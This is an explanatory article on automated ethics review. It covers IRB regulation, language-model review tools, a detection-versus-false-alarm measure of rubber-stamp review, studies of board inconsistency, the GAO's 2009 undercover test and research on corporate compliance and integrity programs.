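# Automated ethics review and the risk of rubber-stamp compliance in AI organizations

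## What ethics review does, and what makes it a rubber stamp

An ethics review checks, before a project goes ahead, whether it could wrong or harm people. The reviewers can change the project or stop it. Hospitals and universities have run such reviews for decades, and technology companies now run their own for new products and AI models. Automated ethics review uses software for some or all of this work. The review tool is now usually a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) with a set of instructions and often the institution's own rules. Supporters expect automation to make reviews faster and more consistent. Critics fear that it will turn reviews into a rubber stamp, a formality whose outcome hardly depends on what anyone submits.

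### Who reviews what

In the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB, reviews research on people. Most other countries call the same body a research ethics committee. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted about 2,300 IRBs, most of them at universities (*Institutional Review Boards*, 2023). Independent boards, which belong to no research institution, reviewed 25 percent of the investigational drug research in the Food and Drug Administration's data in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021.

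IRBs owe much of their present form to the scandal over the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. After the press exposed the study in 1972, Congress passed a law that required review boards and set up a commission on research ethics. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out ethical principles for research on people. According to *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies turned those principles into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, in 1991. It stayed almost unchanged until a large revision in 2017.

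The current text, online in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires a board to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and university officials cannot approve a study without the board's approval. To approve a study, members must find that it keeps risks to participants low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and knowledge, and that the researchers will choose participants fairly, obtain informed consent and protect privacy.

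Under the same regulation, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. If a team wanted to measure how well a chatbot shifts people's political views, the board would weigh the risk to the volunteers but not how a campaign might later use the result.

Most company decisions never reach an IRB. The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise brings under the policy, and most product work is privately funded. The rule also defines research as work "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", whereas a company that compares two checkout pages is trying to increase sales. A decision to release a model is usually not a study of people either. Stored data also falls outside the rule if nobody can readily identify the people it came from. The Congressional Research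 Service notes that AI is making such data easier to re-identify, and it lists as an open question whether the rule should cover the use of identifiable private data to develop AI applications.

Companies that test drugs or medical devices on people are an exception, because they answer to separate Food and Drug Administration rules, which have their own IRB requirement. But the 2017 revision did not extend the Common Rule to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017). The best-known case in this gap is Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, in which the company altered the mix of posts in users' feeds and measured the mood of what they then wrote. Schroeder (2016) argued that the experiment exposed a loophole that lets federally funded bodies avoid oversight by working with private companies. An IRB office at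 the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences wrote in *We are all research subjects, even though we may not know it* (2016) that most projects of this type fall outside an IRB's purview.

Companies set up their own reviews, mostly by choice. For a product change, the reviewers may be a panel of privacy, legal and policy staff. For the release of a new AI model, safety staff typically test it for dangerous abilities and advise the executives who decide. These reviews may be part of a compliance program, which works through rules, monitoring and punishment, or an integrity program, which relies more on shared values and employees' own judgment. Either way, the reviewers' authority usually comes from company policy, and the executives who wrote the policy can generally overrule them, whereas a university president cannot overrule an IRB's refusal.

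### The steps of a review, and where software enters

Any ethics review has roughly six steps: describing the project, sorting it by risk, looking for problems, weighing them, deciding, and following up. Software can be used at any step, in a small role (drafting text, screening for gaps) or a large one (recommending or deciding the outcome).

The team that wants to do the project supplies the description, usually on an intake form that asks what the team will do and to whom. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) offers researchers one AI tool that drafts a study protocol and another that moves existing project information into the university's template. It warns that the second tool's drafts may be incomplete or wrong and tells the study team to check them. *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions*, from Northeastern University's research office, supplies ready-made prompts for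 writing recruitment flyers in neutral language. Drafting tools shape the only account of the project that most reviewers will ever read, even though drafting looks like the most harmless role for a tool.

Triage determines how much attention a project gets. The Common Rule sorts research into three tracks. Some research is exempt, though a few exempt categories still need a limited check. Research on an official list can get expedited review if it carries minimal risk, meaning no more than the risk of daily life or a routine examination. A single experienced board member can do this review. All other research goes to a meeting of the board. The tracks differ in possible outcomes as well as speed, because an expedited reviewer may approve a study or require changes but may not reject it.

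Software is already common at this step, and some of it is simple. More than 400 researchers used a self-service tool in the first year of a new board at Vanderbilt University to find out whether their studies needed review and by which board, according to *One year in, Vanderbilt's SBER IRB evolves with researcher feedback* (2026). Appalachian State University has a language-model tool that suggests whether an application may qualify for exemption, but the IRB office still makes the official determination (*Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*, 2025). Federal rules leave room for software to do more than suggest, because the 2017 revision dropped a proposed requirement that institutions make exemption decisions in specified ways. HHS is also considering wider exemptions for low-risk research, according to its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*. If it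 adopts them, more studies will depend on the sorting step alone. Companies also sort, and Meta has automated much of its triage of product changes.

Most of the new university tools look for problems in applications. UAB's IRBY reads the form and all its attachments before submission and points out incomplete or unclear sections. The University of California, San Francisco and the software firm Huron are building a tool that checks determinations, fills in checklists and flags compliance gaps, and they eventually want it to review whole applications before researchers submit them (UC Tech, *AI your IRB*, 2025). These tools mainly search for missing or inconsistent information, which is a different problem from whether a study is ethical. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) goes further with a prototype for the social sciences. The prototype sends a proposal to a language model, which compares it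 with the Belmont Report and other codes and returns a structured report on the ethical issues within 30 to 60 seconds.

The report also contains a risk score from 1 to 5, so the tool weighs problems as well as finding them. Grohmann intends the score for researchers preparing an application and rules out using it in the committee's decision. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a larger role for language models. With access to a board's own policies, past questions and past decisions, they would screen applications, do a preliminary analysis, check consistency and support the members' decision. The models could serve as institutional memory, since many boards have no searchable record of their past decisions and similar studies can be assigned to different review tracks. Grohmann objects that a model trained on one committee's decisions would also learn that committee's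 biases.

The Common Rule requires a majority of the board members present to approve research at a meeting. Members are people whose names, degrees and employers the institution must keep on file. Expedited review must also be done by a board member. So a tool can recommend a decision but, on any natural reading, cannot vote on it. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also leave final determinations to humans. No comparable federal rule binds a company's product panel, so the panel could let software approve a change outright if company policy allowed it.

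Tool builders give the least attention to follow-up after a study is approved. An IRB must review riskier studies again at least once a year and can suspend approval if researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. It can also send someone to watch the consent process. The Food and Drug Administration told the GAO that it is exploring AI tools to help it inspect more IRBs.

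### Testing for a rubber stamp

A rubber stamp can be defined as a review whose outcome hardly depends on what a team submits. This definition can be tested with two numbers, whereas nobody can check the term when people use it only as an insult.

The detection rate, h, is the share of seriously flawed projects that the review stops or changes because of the flaw. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound projects that it stops or changes. If both are near zero, almost everything passes. If both are high and equal, the review stops or changes many projects, but a dangerous project is as likely to get through as a harmless one. The difference h − f measures how much the outcome depends on whether a project is seriously flawed. Medical statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

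A hypothetical company reviews 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 have a serious flaw and 950 are sound. Here is how four different reviews would treat them.

| Review | h | f | h − f | Flawed projects stopped or changed | Sound projects stopped or changed | Passed untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 40 | 19 | 941 |
| Erratic | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 3 | 57 | 940 |
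| Open door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Roadblock | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 35 | 665 | 300 |

The selective and the erratic review both approve about 94 percent of projects, but the selective one catches 40 flawed projects and the erratic one catches 3. A manager who saw only the approval rate could not tell them apart. If p is the share of projects that are flawed, h the share of flawed projects the review catches, and f the share of sound projects it intervenes in, then the share that passes untouched is 1 − [p × h + (1 − p) × f]. With p at 5 percent, f has nineteen times the weight of h. When serious flaws are rare, the approval rate therefore mostly reflects how often the review intervenes in sound projects.

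Real approval rates are even harder to interpret, because they usually include projects that passed after changes. A board that fixed every dangerous study and then approved it would have a perfect detection rate and a 100 percent approval rate. Under the Common Rule, reviewers on the expedited track cannot reject a study. A review process known to be strict may also receive few bad projects, because teams fix or drop them beforehand.

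The measure has weak points. The words "because of the flaw" matter, since a board that returns a dangerous drug trial over a spelling mistake has not detected the danger. But a reviewer who writes "privacy safeguards are inadequate" on every file will be right about the files where they are inadequate, and only a high f shows that the reviewer isn't telling files apart. A board that returns projects over their wording and misses every real flaw would score below zero. The score h − f also doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. A review with h at 0.96 and f at 0.30 scores 0.66, which is lower than the selective review, but an organization whose failures could kill people might reasonably prefer it because it misses 2 flawed projects where the selective review misses 10.

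Judging a review requires knowing which projects were flawed, which is difficult in practice. The GAO found that federal inspections check whether IRBs follow the regulations, but that the responsible agencies have not assessed how well the reviews protect people, partly because no validated measures exist. It suggested options such as mock protocols, which are invented studies sent through a board to test its review. HHS then gathered experts to discuss the options. The GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but noted that HHS had not put any new approach into practice.

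### Catching problems and deliberating

Deliberation means people spotting a problem, weighing reasons for and against, and being able to change the decision as a result. A review can catch problems without it. A tool that automatically blocks any project using customers' photographs to train face recognition might have an excellent h − f, and so not be a rubber stamp by the definition above, even though nobody in the organization deliberated. People can also deliberate and still miss a serious problem, as when five conscientious reviewers argue for an hour about a consent form and overlook the dose that will hurt someone.

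The Common Rule requires review boards to record some evidence of deliberation. Their minutes must give the votes for, against and abstaining, the reasons for requiring changes to a study or rejecting it, and a summary of how members discussed and resolved disputed issues. An approval rate doesn't show whether members deliberated, because a board could approve 99 of 100 studies after debating each one or without opening the files.

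A review tool could help a committee catch more problems while weakening its deliberation. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who want such tools, acknowledge that members who believe the software has done the hard part may engage less with a proposal and, over time, lose the ethical skill that review depends on. Zhao (2025) reported that other proponents hope software will handle errors and omissions so that people can spend their time on harder questions. The outcome depends a good deal on how an institution uses the time it saves. Critics in Zhao's article worried that commercial IRBs would put efficiency ahead of thoroughness.

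For known kinds of flaws, there is a strong argument that only detection matters to the people at risk, since a participant protected by software is as safe as one protected by a committee. The argument is weaker for new kinds, because a measured detection rate covers only flaws that somebody already knew to look for. So far, noticing unlisted harms has depended on people who are in the habit of asking questions. The idea that review tools weaken that habit is still mostly conjecture. Grohmann found little debate of such concerns in the research ethics literature, and even less empirical work that tests them.

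## How human ethics boards behave

Automating ethics review can only remove deliberation that an institution already does. Researchers have been trying to measure that deliberation since 1969, when Barber and colleagues interviewed one person at each of 300 boards that reviewed medical research. *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a National Academies Press digest of early work, reports that 34 percent of those boards had never changed or rejected a project.

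By the mid-1970s, boards were intervening more. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum studied 61 institutions for the commission that later wrote the Belmont Report, and found that boards had changed, or asked for more information about, half of the projects they reviewed. Rejection remained rare. A study published in 1984 followed 168 new protocols through one hospital board over a year, and the board rejected none of them. It deferred 13, of which nine were resubmitted and approved, and the researchers who had proposed the other four dropped them.

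The largest share of the boards' changes in the 1970s study concerned consent forms and procedures. Gray's team compared the original forms with the edited ones and found no significant difference in readability or completeness. By those measures, much of the boards' most visible work left participants no better informed.

### What members talk about

In *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule* (2012), Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at 10 leading academic medical centers between November 2006 and July 2009. The boards reviewed 104 applications in these meetings. The team read each application to identify which of seven Common Rule criteria applied to the study and still needed attention because the researchers had not adequately addressed them in writing. It then checked the transcripts to see whether anyone at the meeting had raised those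 criteria. The published figure for consent covers all 104 reviews.

| Criterion | Reviews where the board needed to raise it | Reviews where nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Keeping risks low | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Comparing risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
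| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |

Members almost always discussed consent, and in 88 percent of reviews they asked questions or requested changes about it. They usually discussed vulnerable groups and ways to lower risk. But when an application lacked a proper comparison of risks and benefits, in most cases nobody at the meeting supplied one. That comparison probably takes more judgment than any other item under review, and a board can't settle it by rewording a document.

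Critics have sometimes made these results sound worse than they are. The boards raised the protection of vulnerable populations in 48 of the 55 reviews that called for it, but *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, a 2016 critique, cites the results as evidence of a deeply flawed system in which boards rarely discussed the subject.

The recordings are also now 17 to 20 years old, and ten leading medical centers do not represent 2,300 boards. Silence is hard to interpret too, because a member who had read the application at home and thought the risks acceptable may have seen no reason to say so. Lidz judged the boards less harshly than many who quote him. In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), he called the discussions thoughtful and serious but said they "just sometimes don't cover everything." He thought members tended to take the benefit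 of research for granted. He proposed giving the chair a checklist and having staff handle some routine matters, such as privacy, so that members had more time for safety and risk.

Whether a study is worth its risks depends partly on its design, since a trial that cannot answer its own question exposes volunteers to harm for nothing. More recent work suggests that boards still get little help judging design. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the manuals, templates and checklists of 35 non-profit institutions that accounted for about 40 percent of the submissions in a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database from 2018 to 2021. They looked for keywords on 15 aspects of scientific merit and counted even a bare mention. Nearly all the institutions mentioned study design, but only 53 percent mentioned ways of reducing bias, such as keeping patients and doctors unaware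 of who gets which treatment, and 10 percent mentioned controlling for confounders, the outside factors that can distort a result. These figures describe the written guidance, not what happens in board meetings, and a board with a good statistician may not need a manual that covers confounders. Federal regulations don't fill the gap, however. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board at Emplify Health, said in *IRBs Inconsistently Assess Scientific Merit* that they set out the criteria and leave boards to decide how to apply them.

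### One study, many boards

If boards have that much discretion, they may reach different conclusions about the same study. Sending one application to several boards would test this.

For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz wrote three medical research protocols, each with serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. They sent them to 32 institutional review boards at major universities, and 22 took part. According to the abstract, the boards consistently withheld approval, but their reasons varied widely. According to the National Academies Press digest, however, a substantial number of boards "approved the flawed designs." Both accounts could be right if boards accepted a bad design but withheld approval of the protocol because of its consent form. Most boards did object to the consent forms, though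 they disagreed about what was wrong with them.

A researcher who fixed only what a particular board had complained about might have resubmitted a study that was still dangerous and had it approved. The 22 boards could therefore have had a mediocre detection rate despite their perfect record of refusals. This research on the boards is 44 years old, and the boards knew they were taking part. It also started an argument that is still going on. The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design wasn't a board's job.

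British researchers have since repeated the exercise in several forms. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2007) compared decisions on 18 applications, each reviewed independently by three committees in the same health region. The committees agreed on 11 and split on 7. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.286, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 0.73. The sample was too small to show whether the committees agreed only by chance or fairly well.

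*Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) describes a more realistic test. The researchers sent the protocol for a real trial to 12 UK committees whose members did not know that anyone else had it. The trial would compare two common ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions and enroll every eligible baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees eventually approved it, and three refused because they considered opt-out consent invalid.

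This disagreement differed from the one in 1982 because nobody had planted a flaw in the protocol. Reasonable people disagree about opt-out consent, so a committee on either side had not necessarily missed anything. The 12 committees may also have been unusually confident, because 61 of the 88 committees invited to such an exercise declined.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the minutes from that trial with those from two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which coordinates England's committees. In one, 15 committees considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They raised 130 distinct themes, only 8 of which came up in more than half the committees. Six committees refused the trial and nine gave a provisional opinion, meaning they wanted changes or answers first. In the other,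 20 committees considered a study of sleeping boxes for babies who share a bed with their parents. Five refused it and 15 gave a provisional opinion. Most of a committee's concerns were shared by at least half of the other committees in only one of the 47 reviews across the three exercises. The minutes did not clearly show why similar discussions ended in different opinions.

Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees spend a lot of time on matters of little ethical importance. This is a fair criticism for the herbal trial, where 37 of the less common themes were about updating or clarifying the participant information sheet. But their scoring counts every unusual concern as inconsistency, so a committee would score worse for being the only one to spot a lethal dose. The committees in the Health Research Authority's two exercises also knew that the reviews were not real and could not question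 the researchers, which probably made them harsher. When the committees in the feeding trial could question the investigators, most of their doubts ended in approval.

The American evidence is mostly about delay and contradictory demands. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, reviewed 52 studies and found that boards reviewing identical protocols sometimes asked for competing revisions. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a mid-2000s survey of 68 hospitals that had all handled the same study. Approval took from one day to 303 days. Most boards expedited the review, others exempted the study, and 17 percent sent it to a full meeting. Expedited reviews took longer than full-meeting reviews, with a median of 30 days compared with 25.

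### The undercover test of 2009

All of these applicants were honest. Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO investigators tested what happens when an applicant lies. Kutz (2009) reported the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

The investigators invented a review board with fictitious officials, a mailbox for an office and no medical expertise. They registered it with HHS through an online form, built a website and advertised "Fast Approval!" Six real companies got in touch, and one sent a protocol, asking the board to approve an additional clinic for an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, the fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency. The investigators turned the company away and destroyed its papers.

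The investigators then invented a medical device company and applied to HHS for an assurance, a declaration that an institution must file before it can receive federal money for research on people. Applicants had to name the board that would review their studies, and the investigators named their own fake board. HHS approved the application. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials told the GAO that they did not check whether the information was true.

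In the last part of the test, the investigators wrote a protocol for a device that would help women heal after surgery. They kept the protocol vague, made up the specifications and gave the device several features that FDA guidance lists as signs of "significant risk." They forged a résumé and a medical license for the lead researcher, and put the real assurance number on the fake company's website. They then sent the protocol to three real independent boards, chosen because their initial paperwork looked lighter than other boards'.

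One board asked for little more than a consent form that someone at a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators rewrote their form using medical information from the internet. They had also told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale. Nobody at the board searched the FDA's online database, which would have quickly shown no such clearance. The members skipped a risk assessment because of this claim, described the device in their minutes as "probably very safe" and approved the study by seven votes to none. They never saw any results from the animal tests mentioned in the protocol.

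The other two boards would not approve it. One asked for the results of the animal tests. The other wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked several questions about where and when the testing would happen. The investigators didn't know enough to invent the answers, so they withdrew. In later interviews, the manager of one of these boards said she had worried about infection and sepsis. A member of the other, with 15 years' experience there, said that nothing in the protocol showed the device was safe to implant. But none of the three boards questioned the forged license or résumé.

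The investigators dealt with HHS and all three boards through online forms, email and fax, and never had to hold a live conversation. Kutz noted that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed the investigators' lack of expertise. A review tool that reads only what applicants upload would have the same weakness, however well it analyzes the text.

The GAO's test shows that a real board could approve a dangerous study based on a lie, but it can't show how often this happens. Even if the GAO had chosen its three boards at random, two refusals out of three would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. The investigators also didn't send the boards a sound protocol for comparison, so the false-alarm rate of the two stricter boards is unknown.

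The board that approved the device stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. HHS added notices to its website warning that registration is not evidence of a board's competence. From July 2009, new rules required every board that reviews FDA-regulated products to register. Registration alone would not have stopped the GAO, which had registered a fake board without difficulty.

### Commercial boards and federal oversight

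All three boards in the test were independent, meaning they charge for their reviews. A company that dislikes one board's questions can try another, so a strict board risks losing business. The board that approved the device advertised its speed. The GAO reported in 2023 that some policymakers have asked whether the profit motive leads certain boards to take on more studies at the expense of protecting participants. Six companies answered an advertisement for "Fast Approval!", which suggests there is some demand for quick reviews.

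But the two boards that refused the device were in the same business, and they refused a paying customer. The financial incentive to approve is real, but it doesn't determine how a board behaves. University boards have a conflict of interest too, because they judge colleagues whose grants help support the institution. There is no accepted measure of how well boards protect people, so nobody can say which arrangement is safer.

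Independent boards nearly doubled their share of investigational drug research between 2012 and 2021, but mergers, partly funded by private equity, have reduced their number. The GAO traced WCG and Advarra to separate series of mergers. Federal policy favors this concentration. The National Institutes of Health announced in 2016 that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funds, and since 2020 HHS-supported research involving more than one institution has had to use a single board. Independent boards are widely thought to have the most experience serving as the single board for such studies.

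A single review ends contradictory demands and 303-day waits, but it also removes the chance that a second board will notice what the first one missed. If two boards each catch 60 percent of serious flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84 percent. Real boards probably overlook many of the same flaws, so the benefit of a second review would be smaller, and smaller still if both boards relied on the same review tool.

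Federal inspectors visit few ethics boards, which limits their value as a second check on reviews. The HHS office responsible aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 a year from 2010 to 2021. Together, that is roughly 6 percent of the country's 2,300 or so boards each year, assuming no board is visited twice. The GAO recommended that both agencies assess every year whether they were inspecting enough. The wider exemptions that HHS is considering would change which studies boards review, but not how well they review them.

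### The missing measure of protection

Federal agencies lack a measure of how well ethics boards protect research participants, and academic research has not supplied one. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) screened more than 4,200 titles and found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, published between 1979 and 2014. About three quarters of them (147) examined administrative processes, such as how boards are organized or how long they take. Just over half reported the views of board members, and only seven studied research participants. None was a controlled trial, in which some projects or boards follow a new procedure and others do not. Sixteen studies discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way.

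The search covered English-language work in medical and psychological databases up to March 2014, so it will have missed some social science research and everything since. But Christine Grady of the National Institutes of Health, who reviewed 45 studies with a colleague, came to the same conclusion. She told CenterWatch, in *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs*, that none of the studies had tried to measure how effective boards were. Measuring this is difficult partly for practical reasons. Nicholls and colleagues mention a team that wanted to follow up studies after approval but had trouble getting ethical approval itself, because it had not asked the researchers for consent to read their applications.

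Boards have a good reputation among the people who deal with them. In the 1970s survey, 96 percent or more of both board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. But hardly any of them could see what the boards had missed.

The nearest thing to a count of the ethical problems that review boards miss is a 1990s review by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, also described in the National Academies Press digest. The committee sampled 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. At least two people read the documents for each study and rated its ethical problems from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14 percent of the studies a 4 or a 5, and all of these studies carried more than minimal risk. Some had consent forms suggesting that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when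 this was highly unlikely.

About 14 percent of the 125 approved studies, or roughly 18, troubled informed outsiders. We can't calculate the reviewers' detection rate from this, because nobody counted the flawed studies they had stopped or repaired. If they had caught another 18 before approval, the rate was 50 percent, and if they had caught 162, it was 90 percent. The committee also chose mostly radiation research, which may not resemble other research.

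### How much judgment there is to lose

This record may encourage people who want to automate ethics review. In the 1970s, boards edited consent forms without making them clearer, and in recordings from 2006 to 2009, consent was still the one subject they almost never skipped. Kutz recalled a 1996 GAO report in which some boards spent one or two minutes on a review, often mostly on the consent form. If the work is largely paperwork, software can do it faster with very little loss. Even the worst failure in the undercover test happened because nobody ran a database search, which a program could run every time.

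The argument is persuasive for consent forms and for facts that can be looked up, but it wrongly treats the average board as the only one that matters. Two of the three boards in the undercover test did their job, and a completeness check explains only part of their success. Software could have flagged that the protocol mentioned animal tests but attached no results, and a fraudulent company might then have made some up. The GAO's investigators gave up because they lacked the technical knowledge to write a reply that would convince reviewers who had some. The recordings also show boards doing a good deal of work beyond paperwork. In 65 of the 82 reviews where the application said too little about keeping risks low, members raised the matter.

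Boards skipped the comparison of risks and benefits in more than half of the reviews that needed it, so members could best spend any time that software saves them on this step. A tool could also take over this step with the least notice, because boards often weren't discussing it anyway. In a national survey published in November 2025, *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, 77 percent of board chairs said that a computer program summarizing the literature on a drug's risks and benefits would help them with early trials in neurology. The same share wanted specific federal guidance, and 67 percent wanted advice from an outside group such as a scientific review committee. According to the article, no one has solved the problem of combining scientific results into a single picture, so even a good summary will often leave the decision open.

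Defenders of boards also argue that boards do much of their good before researchers submit an application, because researchers who expect hard questions abandon their worst ideas and fix the others. The four deferred protocols that researchers dropped at the hospital in the 1984 study may be a small example of this effect. Counting rejections can't test the argument, but if it is right, applications should arrive in good shape. Many of those in the recorded meetings did not. Of the 104 applications, 82 had too little information about keeping risks low, and only 13 compared risks and benefits adequately. However, a badly written application can describe a safe study, and the sample would not have included proposals that researchers had already abandoned.

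Deterrence also requires that applicants can't turn to a less demanding board. The GAO's investigators looked for boards with light paperwork and found one that approved their study. A review tool could deter careless researchers too, if they believed it was hard to satisfy. They might soon stop believing that if they could run a draft through it repeatedly before submitting and change the wording until the warnings stopped.

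## Compliance programs and integrity programs in companies

In a company, employees usually submit their projects to colleagues for review, and they can see how seriously their executives take the reviews. Business and law scholars have studied how company ethics programs affect employees since the early 1990s. Most of this research concerns fraud, bribery and deceptive selling, and it predates language models. It is relevant to review tools because it covers whether a check makes people think harder about what they are doing or gives them a reason to stop thinking about it, which studies of ethics boards rarely address.

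### Paine's two strategies

American companies had a financial reason to set up compliance programs after 1991, when new federal sentencing guidelines let judges reduce the fine of a convicted company that had an effective program. In *Managing for Organizational Integrity*, Lynn Sharp Paine (1994) argued that programs designed around the law, an approach she called a compliance strategy, were too narrow. Lawyers typically run these programs to prevent crimes. The company teaches employees the rules, narrows their discretion, audits their work and punishes violations.

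Under an integrity strategy, managers lead and lawyers help. The company defines its values and tries to build them into everyday decisions, including those about pay and promotion. It still cares about the law and keeps its audits and penalties, so the two strategies overlap. Paine argued for going further because misconduct often grows out of the way a company runs. In 1992, for example, state officials accused the auto repair shops of Sears, the department store chain, of selling customers unnecessary work. Managers had given the staff sales quotas and commissions, which a stricter rule against misleading customers would have left in place.

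Imagine a company with a homework app for teenagers. One team wants to send late-evening messages to students who have stopped using it, in the voice of a cartoon tutor who misses them. Under a compliance strategy, the team fills in a form, and a privacy lawyer checks the users' ages, the terms of service and the opt-out button. The lawyer finds no problems, so the company sends the messages.

Under an integrity strategy, the company also expects the product manager to ask what the messages do for the students. She might realize that a lonely 14-year-old could feel guilty about the cartoon at 11 p.m., and that her team proposed the feature because the team's bonus depends on daily use. No rule requires her to consider this or act on it, but she could send the messages in the afternoon, rewrite them or ask her director to change the bonus.

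The integrity strategy takes more time and can still fail. The manager might hold a thoughtful meeting and then send the messages anyway, because she wants the bonus too. And if the app had users under 13, whose data has special protection under US law, a lawyer with a checklist would be more likely to notice than a manager reflecting on values. Software could do much of the lawyer's work. A language model might even flag the point about lonely teenagers, but somebody with authority over the bonus would still have to act on it. That person may rank well above the product manager. In a later chapter revisiting her 1994 article, Paine added a discussion of corporate boards.

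### What employees reported

Paine made her case with examples. Treviño, Weaver and colleagues (1999), in *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, asked employees of six large American companies what works and what hurts in these programs. They wanted the employees' view because a policy document may describe a program that staff would not recognize.

The team looked at unethical or illegal behavior, awareness of ethical issues, and whether employees asked for advice, brought managers bad news and reported violations. It also asked whether employees thought the program improved decisions and how committed they felt to the company. An approach based on values did best. Treviño and colleagues listed its main elements as leaders' commitment to ethics, fair treatment of employees, rewards for ethical conduct, concern for people outside the company, and consistency between policies and actions.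 A company cannot get most of these by buying or redesigning a review process.

The most harmful factors were a culture of unquestioning obedience and self-interest, and a program that employees believed existed only to protect top management from blame.

A companion study, *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs* (Weaver and Treviño, 1999), surveyed employees at one large financial services company. The more they saw its program as affirming ethical values, the better the results tended to be on seven outcomes. A perceived emphasis on compliance was associated with better results on four of them. Compliance therefore had benefits of its own in this company, though fewer, and the study does not support the idea that rules and monitoring are useless or generally harmful.

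Neither study can show that the programs caused the differences. The researchers asked the same people about the program and its results, at one time. An employee who likes her boss may call the program sincere and also notice less misconduct. Misconduct could also influence the type of program a company adopts. A company that has just had a scandal will often add rules and penalties, so a survey would find a strong emphasis on compliance and plenty of misconduct there even if the new rules were helping. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to introduce a program in some randomly chosen divisions but not others, or at least question the same employees before and after a change.

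The finding about blame needs the same caution. Employees may believe that a program protects top management because they have watched top managers escape blame, in which case the belief results from bad leadership. If an executive defended a harmful product by saying that the review tool had cleared it, staff would have good reason to believe the same, however accurate the tool was.

### Programs that exist on paper

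The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 why an organization might keep a formal structure that does little. Outsiders expect a respectable organization to have certain offices, policies and procedures, and adopting them gives it legitimacy, which helps it attract money and support. But the procedures often get in the way of the work, so managers keep them and let the work go on without them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid inspecting the results too closely, because that would expose the gap. This can happen without anyone lying, since everyone can assume in good faith that someone else is making the procedures work.

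MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied deceptive sales practices at a large financial services firm. The firm had a compliance program, but managers had decoupled it from the business of selling. Employees could see that the program had little to do with how the firm made money, and they stopped taking it seriously. Deceptive selling became routine. In this account, the program was worse than ineffective, because it made the firm look legitimate to outsiders who might otherwise have examined it more closely.

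MacLean and Behnam built their theory from a single case, and they chose a firm where things had gone badly wrong. The case shows how decoupling can make misconduct normal, but not how often that happens. Many firms may have half-ignored compliance programs and still have fairly honest sales staff.

The law may encourage decoupling. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) points out that in many areas of American law, from employment discrimination to securities, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" program. Judges and regulators have trouble telling whether a program really works, especially after the event, and the outward signs of a good program are "easily mimicked." A firm that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy those signs and keep breaking it. Executives may also tolerate misconduct that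 hurts the company as a whole if they collect the gains and bear few of the losses.

Krawiec also argued that even honest companies with committed leaders and sensible incentives must spend extra on compliance, because some employee will eventually break a rule and firms without a program face harsh penalties. She accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but she objected to the law giving so much weight to programs with so little evidence behind them. That evidence is now more than 20 years old, and Ethical Systems concludes in *Compliance & Ethics Programs* that programs have been at least somewhat successful. But it relies on research by organizations that promote such programs or advise companies on them.

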